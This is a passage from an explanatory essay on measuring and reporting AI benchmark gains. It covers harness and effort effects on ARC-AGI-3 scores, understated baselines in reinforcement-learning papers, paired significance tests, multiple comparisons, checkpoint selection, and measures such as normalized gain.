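OpenAI had drawn attention to this difference two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages.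 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of "reasoning effort", which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
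| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At equal effort, changing the harness changes the score by between 35.9 and 80.5 points. This is an interaction like the one between prompts P and Q, but larger. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and very little with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are above 96%. This must be partly because scores so close to 100% have almost no room to rise.

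Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier models' official scores, because those also come from the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so the gain from Sol to Astra is 54.9 points. Many people instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, the figure OpenAI advertised on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. This is the same mistake as comparing 40 with 61. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison.

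To measure the gain with each model using its provider's features, someone would have to run Sol through the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private games. The nearest available figure is 38.3%, which OpenAI measured on the public games with its own version of the harness. Those games seem to be easier for Sol, which scored 13.3% on them with the official harness, compared with its official score of 7.8%. If so, the gain with these features is probably 60 points or more. Astra would then have improved greatly over Sol under either meaning of "identical", although the size of the gain differs.

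ARC Prize argues that a minimal interface, the same for every provider, gives a like-for-like comparison, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available and that customers use them this way, so it recommends comparing models under these production settings. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to treat Sol's 7.8% as the limit of what Sol could do, but that score still isn't comparable with one from another harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

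It also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. The model built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. The people who played the games for comparison had no such tools, and ARC Prize says results from this harness reflect the model and its tools together.

### Comparing scores across budgets

Testers can avoid choosing one budget by measuring both systems at several budgets and comparing the curves. The gain then becomes a function of the budget b, which may be a number of tokens, dollars or attempts:

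G(b) = S(after, b) − S(before, b)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is tested at three budgets per item.

| Budget per item | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| $4 | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| $16 | 62 | 62 | 0 |

A report that used only the $1 budget would show a gain of 15 points, and one that used only the $16 budget would show none. The curves describe the change better because they show that the new version reaches much the same scores for less money. It scores 55 for $1, while the old version needed $4. That may be a large improvement for someone with thousands of routine tasks, but someone with a single important problem might gain nothing.

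Tu and colleagues want to make such curves a standard requirement for claims about reinforcement learning. Their budget is the number of attempts, k. Both models use the same sampling settings, and each test is repeated with at least three random seeds. They suggest summarising each curve by the area under it, which depends less on any one choice of k. They also cite earlier studies in which untrained base models narrowed or closed the gap to trained ones when both had the same number of attempts.

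ARC Prize's costs allow a similar comparison between harnesses. The most expensive Provider Adapter run, at $23,457, cost less than the cheapest Standard run, at $26,098, and scored 34 points higher. Within the range tested, the Provider Adapter's advantage doesn't depend on the tester's budget.

The same figures show that an effort setting does not determine how much a run costs. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost the least of the six, and the run with no reasoning effort cost the most. A model that reasons more before each action may waste fewer actions, which would save money overall. Two tests at the same effort setting can therefore cost very different amounts, so a tester who wants equal budgets has to measure what each system used.

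Curves require many more runs, and the high-budget runs are usually expensive. The tester also has to choose whether to measure the budget in money, tokens or attempts, and each has a problem. Providers can cut prices, different models divide text into tokens differently, and one attempt may be far longer than another.

### Baselines below the published scores

Researchers who develop a training method have more reason to look for settings that suit the newly trained model than for settings that suit the model they started from. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers that claimed to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's "before" score with scores for the same model from its developer or from an independent standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the "before" score was so much lower that Chandak and colleagues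 could not tell what the training had achieved. In several, even the score after training was lower than the developer's or independent evaluation's score for the original model.

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Shao and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless, and nearly all produced large gains on MATH-500. Their baseline was the 49.4% that the model scored with its default prompt. Chandak and colleagues used a figure of 64.3% from the independent evaluation, and two other research groups had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The effect of the baseline on the gains is easy to calculate:

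| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 68.8 (placeholder text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
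| Answers in the right format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

*Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company Graphcore's research group, made the same correction in round numbers and concluded that several of the gains almost disappear. But the last two columns mix conditions, like the comparison of 58 with 60 in the invented example. The trained models were tested with the default prompt, while the higher baselines come from other prompts. The columns may understate the gain, since a better prompt might have helped the trained models too.

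When Chandak and colleagues posted *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that their evidence would look the same if a better harness added 15 points to every score, before and after training. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally be retested with one procedure, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They said their main point was that if better settings alone can raise the score, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers they criticized gave insufficient evidence for their claims. This is a weaker conclusion than that the claims were false, and it seems right.

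*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. According to the abstract, 8.6 points of that gain went beyond format correction. On that estimate, the other 29 points came from the model learning to present its answers properly, and a better prompt or more flexible marking might have produced them without training.

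A summary by the Chinese blogger Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected causes for the others. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tested school arithmetic with an answer format that the base model followed badly. With the usual format, the base model outscored the trained one. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the trained model did no better than the base model's official score, which was obtained with worked examples in the prompt. Most of the other suspected causes are unsuitable sampling settings. Two papers used a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0 or 0.1, and the developer of one of the models warns against 0. For *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the summary mentions only that the starting scores were unusually low and the settings probably differed.

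These causes are informed guesses, since Chandak and colleagues inferred them from the papers' descriptions and ran no new tests. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) overstates Chandak and colleagues' work by calling it an attempted replication. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without worked examples to a base model with them isn't entirely fair, but they argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a method that requires no training. Stoltz and colleagues also cite a similar result from another field. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves a class of physics equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 underreported the performance of the standard methods.

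Shao and colleagues responded in part by repeating their training under several prompts, and they report that the results held up even though the starting score depended heavily on the prompt. This is better evidence for a gain than the original comparison, because the baseline and the trained model use the same prompt each time. The cause of the gain remains uncertain. Useless rewards worked on Qwen models but mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues think the training brought out habits the Qwen models already had, such as reasoning in code. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, advises researchers to test new methods on several model families and to include a run with useless rewards for comparison.

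Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and the models' answers to every item. Anyone could then run both versions under the same prompt, settings and marking rule, and see how much of the gain remains.

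## Telling a gain from chance

Two runs of the same system rarely produce exactly the same score, even under identical conditions. A difference between two scores is good evidence of a gain only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. Other sciences have long had methods for judging this, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply them to tests of language models.

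### Where chance comes in

One source of chance is the choice of questions, because the test's makers could have written different ones, some of which would have suited the new version better or worse. Another source is the randomness in the model's answers. If the change is more training, the training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the training texts, so another random seed would have produced a slightly different model.

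Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of the items "data noise" and the effect of the answers "prediction noise". Measured as variances (squared typical distances from the average), they add up:

total variance = variance from the items + variance from the answers

Item noise, the variation in scores due to the choice of questions, exists even for a model that never changes its answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If each model would get about half of all such questions right, its score will typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better. Running both models again on the same questions wouldn't reveal this variation, because they would score 50 and 52 again.

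An evaluator who cares only about the particular questions in a test can ignore item noise, as might be the case for a driving-theory test with a published question list. A claim about mathematics problems in general has to account for item noise. A claim that a training *method* works, rather than just that one trained model is better, also has to account for variation between training seeds.

### The 200-item example without pairing

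In the invented example, the system got 120 of 200 items right before the change and 134 after it, a gain of 7 points. The standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from its true value that chance alone produces. If the test marks each of n items right or wrong and the score is p, written as a fraction, then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 3.5 points for the score of 60% and 3.3 points for the score of 67%. When two scores are independent, the squares of their standard errors add up:

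SE of G = √(SE²before + SE²after) = 4.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Such intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from −2.4 to 16.4 points, which includes zero, so on this calculation the gain could easily be chance. A true gain of 15 points would also fit the data, so the result isn't evidence that nothing changed.

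### The same example with pairing

The system took the same 200 items before and after the change, so neither version had an easier test. The calculation above instead treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of 200 items, and its wide interval allows for the possibility that one set was easier than the other.

The paired calculation subtracts the two marks on each item. The difference is +1 for the 26 gained items, −1 for the 12 lost items and 0 for the other 162. The average is 14/200, or 7 points, as before. The standard error now depends on how much these 200 differences vary. If dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average, then

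SE of G = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))) = √(37.02 / (200 × 199)) = 3.0 points

| Calculation | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7 | 4.8 | −2.4 to 16.4 |
| Paired | 7 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 13.0 |

The paired interval excludes zero. Statisticians call such a result significant at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no true gain, a difference at least this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

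Pairing changes the verdict because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same items. Miller gives the relationship as

SE²paired = SE²before + SE²after − 2 × r × SEbefore × SEafter

where r is the correlation between the two versions' marks, about 0.6 in this example. If the versions' successes had nothing to do with each other, we would expect about 54 gained items and 40 lost ones. The gain would still be 7 points, but the paired standard error would be 4.8, the same as the unpaired one. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the totals of 60% and 67%, which is a good reason to publish the result on every item.

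McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 38 items whose result changed. If the change to the system had no effect, each of these items would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The probability that 38 tosses split at least as unevenly as 26 to 12, in either direction, is 3.4%. A common approximation is

χ² = (|26 − 12| − 1)² / (26 + 12) = 4.45

which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free software library that makes the exact calculation when fewer than 25 items changed and uses the approximation otherwise. By either method, the developer has fair evidence of a gain, though its size could be anything from 1 to 13 points.

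### Asking each item more than once

With one answer per item, the standard error combines item noise and answer noise. Asking each item several times and averaging the marks reduces the answer noise. Wang shows how much this helps on HumanEval, the programming test, which has 164 items, for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Calculation | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
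|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The two methods work best together because pairing removes the difficulty that an item has for both models, while averaging removes the luck in their answers. Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, answer noise is usually the larger. In one comparison, Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to test two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per item, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints from each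 run.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the totals, which is that the standard error of a paired difference is roughly equal to that of a single score. In the 200-item example, the standard error is 3.0 for the difference and 3.3 to 3.5 for the scores. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of test.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can make the items differ more. A model that gets one item right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might, at a lower temperature, always pass the first and always fail the second. In an example where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero while the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4 both times, but averaging repeated answers to each item can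 no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the items at 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8.

Evaluators can check their error estimates by running an unchanged model, called a frozen control, through the whole before-and-after procedure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan studied harmful tendencies, but the same logic applies to capabilities. Two samples from one model should not differ by more than the stated error, and in Kaplan's tests they didn't.

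### Repeating the training

Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the noise from training. Wang points out that a longer test doesn't average it away either, because a training seed can affect many items at once. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, statistically significant differences were more common than item and answer noise would predict on NQ, a question-answering test, and less common on another test, HellaSwag. Training noise therefore has to be measured in each case by training several copies of the model.

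Suppose three copies trained with different seeds gain 7, 2 and 6 points. The average gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.5. With only three copies, the 95% confidence interval must extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average instead of 1.96, so it runs from −1.6 to 11.6. Because this interval includes zero, the developer could have one clearly better model and still not know whether the method would work again.

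### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each item as separate evidence. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

Miller's correction for such clusters compares each item's score sᵢ with the average s̄:

SE²clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

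The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to get the items in a cluster right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. For a gain, the paired differences replace the scores.

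A modest correlation is enough to change the conclusion in the 200-item example. Suppose the items came from 20 passages with ten questions each, and the paired differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.1. This would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, raising it to 4.2 points. The interval would then run from −1.2 to 15.2 points, which includes zero.

Repeated answers and rewordings form clusters too. Ten answers to each of 200 items are still evidence about 200 items, and treating them as 2,000 items would make the standard error far too small. Kaplan asks most questions in six wordings and uses the question as the unit of analysis. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Solomon Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

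### Small tests

On a test as small as the 30-problem AIME contest, chance alone can change a model's score by several points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the 2024 contest and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure seems too high, because if a model's answers are independent, the standard deviation of its AIME score can be at most 9.1 points, which occurs when it has an even chance on every problem. In the study's table of ten-run averages, most of the standard deviations on the 2024 contest are between 3 and 7 points. That is still enough to make a single run unreliable, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests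 this small.

They also retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Several of these started from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table shows average scores over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 2.4 |
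| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 |

Open-RS3's 29.7% is close to what Tu and colleagues found in their retest, and again far below its developers' figure.

The ± figures describe single runs. The standard error of a ten-run average is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On the 2024 contest, Open-RS3's gain of 1.0 has a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be chance. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 has a standard error of 2.6, so answer noise is unlikely to explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare the trained models' averages with the spread of the starting model's single runs, and take the overlap as a sign that most of the gains aren't significant. This comparison is too strict, because averages vary much less than single runs.

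The ten runs make the gains look more certain than they are, because every run uses the same 30 problems. The 2025 contest has 30 different problems, so it provides a rough check on item noise. DeepScaleR gained almost as much there, while FastCuRL's gain was smaller. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that, of the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests.

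The results were different for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model at the centre of the dispute over baselines. It scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in this study, and three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. All four models went through the same evaluation procedure, and the standard deviations between runs were below 2 points, so gains of 12 to 15 points are far too large to be chance variation in the answers.

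### The smallest gain a test can detect

A test's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result when there is a true gain of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level,

smallest detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of G

For the 200-item test, this is 2.8 × 3.05, or 8.5 points. If the true gain were 7 points, the measured gain would fail to reach significance more than a third of the time. Significant results would tend to overestimate the true gain, because only measured gains above about 6 points would be significant.

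Miller turns the formula around to show how many items an evaluator needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²before/K + σ²after/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gain of interest, K is the number of answers per item, the two σ² terms are the answer variances, and ω² measures how much the true gain varies from item to item. With plausible made-up values and no answer noise, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 items. On a test with 198 items and noisy answers, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable gain from about 13 points to 7.5. Even an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6, because more answers per item don't reduce ω².

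Power falls further when an evaluator looks at parts of a test. In Part B of the 200-item example, the system gained 4 items and lost 10, a fall of 6 points. McNemar's test gives an 18% probability of a split at least this uneven if the change had no effect, so the fall could easily be due to chance. But the paired interval runs from −13.3 to 1.3 points, so the developer can't claim that Part B is unharmed. Kaplan argues that every report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed.

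Chance affects results on most very hard tests too. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks, and once models can solve some of them, which ones they solve depends partly on chance. Wang accepts that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain about a sample of one, since luck would be such an implausible explanation. For testers who want to keep using small, hard tests, Wang suggests collecting more information per task than a single pass or fail.

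### Comparing many models

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison. Four models make six pairs, and if the six tests were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The rate was below 26% because each model appears in three pairs, so the tests weren't independent.

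The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it reduced the risk to 4.2%. Holm's correction gives the same protection but is less strict. It applies the divided threshold only to the smallest probability, then relaxes it step by step for the others. Mandujano Reyes also recommends running a single overall test for any difference among the models before comparing pairs.

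Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three after. Pairing reduced the standard errors but left the uncorrected count at five, so it doesn't always change the conclusion.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to published MMLU scores for nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with 14,042 questions in the test, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Each would have been significant as the only comparison, but ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas had only total scores and couldn't compare the models question by question. A paired analysis might find some of the three gaps significant.

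### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers often test many checkpoints and report the one with the highest score. Luck inflates that score, just as it inflates the score of the best of twenty prompts. If k checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with standard deviation s, the best score will on average exceed the true level by about

1.2 × s for k = 5, 1.5 × s for k = 10, and 1.9 × s for k = 20

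The starting model in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The best of ten such runs would score about 36% on average, which is close to FastCuRL's average after training. A developer who tested ten checkpoints once each and reported only the best score could therefore report a gain of 7 points even if training had not improved the model.

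Rerunning the chosen checkpoint and reporting only the new score removes the advantage it got from random variation in its answers. But the checkpoint may also have scored highest because it happened to suit these particular items, and a rerun on the same items keeps that advantage. Developers should therefore choose checkpoints, like prompts, using items that aren't in the test.

### The objection that differences are unreliable

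Psychologists once had a more basic objection to measuring gains. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"—or Should We?*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, however researchers adjust them. Part of the case against gains concerns reliability, the share of the variance among test-takers' scores that reflects real differences between them. If both tests have reliability r and the same spread of scores, and if c is the correlation between scores before and after, then

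reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Even with two good tests, the gain can be much less reliable than either score. If each test has a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.8, the gain has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5.

Suppose the scores on each test have a variance of 100, with 90 from real differences between test-takers and 10 from error. Test-takers who did well on the first test mostly do well on the second, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences and leaves only 20 of variance from them. The errors are independent, so they don't cancel, and their variances add up to 20. Half of the variance in the gains is therefore error.

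Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, replied that the textbook formula assumes the least favourable case. With standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the full version is

reliability of the gain = (σ₁²r₁ + σ₂²r₂ − 2σ₁σ₂c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂c)

Teaching often changes the spread of scores, because some pupils benefit more than others. If the standard deviation doubles from 5 to 10 between two tests, each with a reliability of 0.9 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, the gain's reliability is 0.72, compared with 0.5 if the spread stays the same. Williams and Zimmerman argue that nobody can dismiss gains just because they are differences, but they don't claim that gains are usually reliable.

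They add that the errors on the two tests may be correlated, so that subtracting one score from the other removes part of them. Cronbach and Furby had allowed for this by distinguishing "linked" scores, which share a condition such as the same observer, from independent ones. In the example above, if shared errors raised the correlation between the observed scores from 0.8 to 0.85, the error variance of the gain would fall from 20 to 10 and its reliability would rise to 0.67. Comparing two versions of a language model item by item has a similar benefit, because both face the same easy and hard items.

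Reliability matters most when ranking many systems by how much they improved. With a reliability of 0.5, luck would account for much of the order. Cronbach and Furby also warn that raw gains tend to favour those with low first scores. Some of those scores are low because of bad luck, which is unlikely to recur, so the next score tends to rise even without real improvement.

Estimating one gain is a different problem from comparing gains across systems. If every system improved by exactly 7 points, the reliability of the gains would be zero because there would be no real differences between them, but an evaluator could still measure the 7 points precisely. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, pointed out that a test for change can become more powerful as the reliability of the differences falls. Humphreys and Drasgow, in *Paradoxes,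 contradictions, and illusions*, see no contradiction in this but insist that a powerful test still needs a reliable underlying measure. Cronbach and Furby themselves say that, for a single group, the difference between the average scores is the best available estimate of the average gain.

For an experiment that compares two treatments, Cronbach and Furby recommend comparing final scores instead of gains. This advice suits developers who apply two training methods to the same starting model. Each gain is a final score minus the same baseline score, so the difference between the gains equals the difference between the final scores, and any error in the baseline cancels out.

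## How large a gain is on one test

A developer with good evidence that a gain is real still has to say how large it is. Suppose one system improves from 60% to 67% on a test and another improves from 90% to 97%. Both gain 7 points, but the two gains differ in size on other common measures. In this table, p is the score before the change and q is the score after it, both as fractions.

| Measure | Formula | 60% to 67% | 90% to 97% |
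|---|---|---|---|
| Points | q − p | 7 points | 7 points |
| Relative gain | (q − p) / p | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Error reduction | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 17.5% | 70% |
| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 1.35 | 3.59 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The first system's odds rise from 1.5 to 2.03, and the second's from 9 to 32.3. So the two gains are equal in points, but the first is larger in relative terms and the second is much larger by the other two measures.

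### Choosing a measure

Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more tasks will succeed. A company with 1,000 tasks like those in the test would complete 70 more in either case, so the two gains are equally valuable if every success is worth the same.

Error reduction matters more to someone who wants to run the system unsupervised. The first system's failure rate fell from one in every 2.5 tasks to about one in 3, while the second's fell from one in 10 to one in 33. The second system can therefore complete many more tasks in a row than before until someone has to step in.

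Relative gain is useful when successes are rare and attempts are easy to repeat. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% halves the average number of attempts needed per success. But a low baseline can make a small change look large. Going from 1% to 3%, for example, is a relative gain of 200%. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which describes a method for improving the instructions given to models, reports an average improvement of 36.1% over its "Direct" baseline across 19 model-test pairs. The researchers warn that this is an average of relative changes, not of percentage points, and that pairs with low baselines can contribute a lot to it.

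The odds ratio combines relative gain and error reduction as (1 + relative gain) / (1 − error reduction). It treats success and failure alike, so counting failures instead of successes turns 1.35 into 1/1.35. It suits comparisons between easy and hard items if a change multiplies the odds of success on every item by about the same factor. Even then, the odds ratio of the total score can understate that factor. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success on half the items and a 90% chance on the rest, for an expected total of 50%. Tripling the odds on every item raises the chances to 25% and 96.4% and the expected total to 60.7%, an odds ratio of only 1.55.

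*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark, but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The researchers calculated that the share of the benchmark gain that failed to reach the real data was 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and 60.0% as error reduction. The benchmark gain was larger on all three scales and for all eight training seeds, so the direction of the result is secure, but a claim that "about four fifths" of the gain disappears would depend on the scale.

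### Normalized gain in physics teaching

The error rate is 1 − p before the change and 1 − q after it, so it falls by q − p. Dividing this fall by the original error rate gives the error reduction, (q − p) / (1 − p). Education research uses the same measure, which physics teachers call the normalized gain, g, and usually describe as the gain divided by the largest possible gain.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) made the measure popular with a survey of 62 introductory physics courses, whose 6,542 students took a mechanics test before and after the course. The 14 traditional courses averaged a g of 0.23, and the 48 courses that used discussion and hands-on activities averaged 0.48. Hake acknowledged that his way of collecting results favoured outstanding courses.

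He argued that g allowed a fair comparison between classes that started at different levels. Across the 62 courses, the raw gain correlated with the first score at −0.49, since classes that already knew more had less room to improve. For g, the correlation was only +0.02.

Later studies disagreed. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) used data from 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain (g) is biased towards groups with high first scores. The paper compared g with Cohen's d, the gain in average score divided by the standard deviation of the students' scores. Suppose two classes each gain 14 points, one starting from 30% and the other from 65%, and the standard deviation is 20 points in both. Then d is 0.7 for each class, but g is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The paper cites a study in which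 men appeared to learn more than women on normalized gain but not on any other measure.

According to *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), physics teachers most often look at normalized gain, while social scientists outside physics more often report an effect size such as Cohen's d. Cohen's d is harder to apply to a single AI system because there is no class of students whose scores would give a standard deviation.

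AI researchers also use normalized gain, sometimes under another name. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses the same formula to measure the "headroom closed" on different kinds of task. The researchers wanted to know whether training had particularly helped the kind of task on which the model was weakest, but a low starting score leaves more room for a large gain in points. They also compared the weakest kind with another that started almost as low, in case any low score would have risen. This precaution was sensible because dividing by the headroom makes a comparison fair only if the same effort removes the same share of errors at every level, and the last few errors are often the hardest to remove.

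### Why twice the score isn't twice the ability

The measures disagree partly because a test score counts right answers, and that count need not be proportional to ability. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal steps represent equal amounts. The step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another.

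A score is on a ratio scale as a count of right answers, since 40 is twice as many as 20, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability, meaning that it ranks systems without showing how far apart they are. Suppose system X gets 20 of 100 hard items right and system Y gets 40. The test makers then add 100 easy items that both systems always get right, so X now scores 60% and Y scores 70%. Y's score has gone from twice X's to about 1.17 times X's, although neither system has changed.

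Comparing gains in points requires an interval scale, and Nissen and colleagues note that normalized gain requires one too. The scores alone don't show that going from 60% to 67% takes as much additional ability as going from 90% to 97%. Item response theory is one way to construct an interval scale for the latent ability θ. If all items have a discrimination of 1, raising θ by one unit adds one unit to the log-odds of success on every item. The scale depends on the model fitting the answers. Its zero is still arbitrary, so even an evaluator who trusts the model can't say that one system is twice as able as another.

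Some tests record a quantity with a true zero, such as running time or profit. Ratios are then meaningful, at least for that quantity. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares two ways of scoring such results, where J is the system's result, J₀ is a baseline result and J₁ is a reference result:

linear score = (J − J₀) / (J₁ − J₀)

log-ratio score = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

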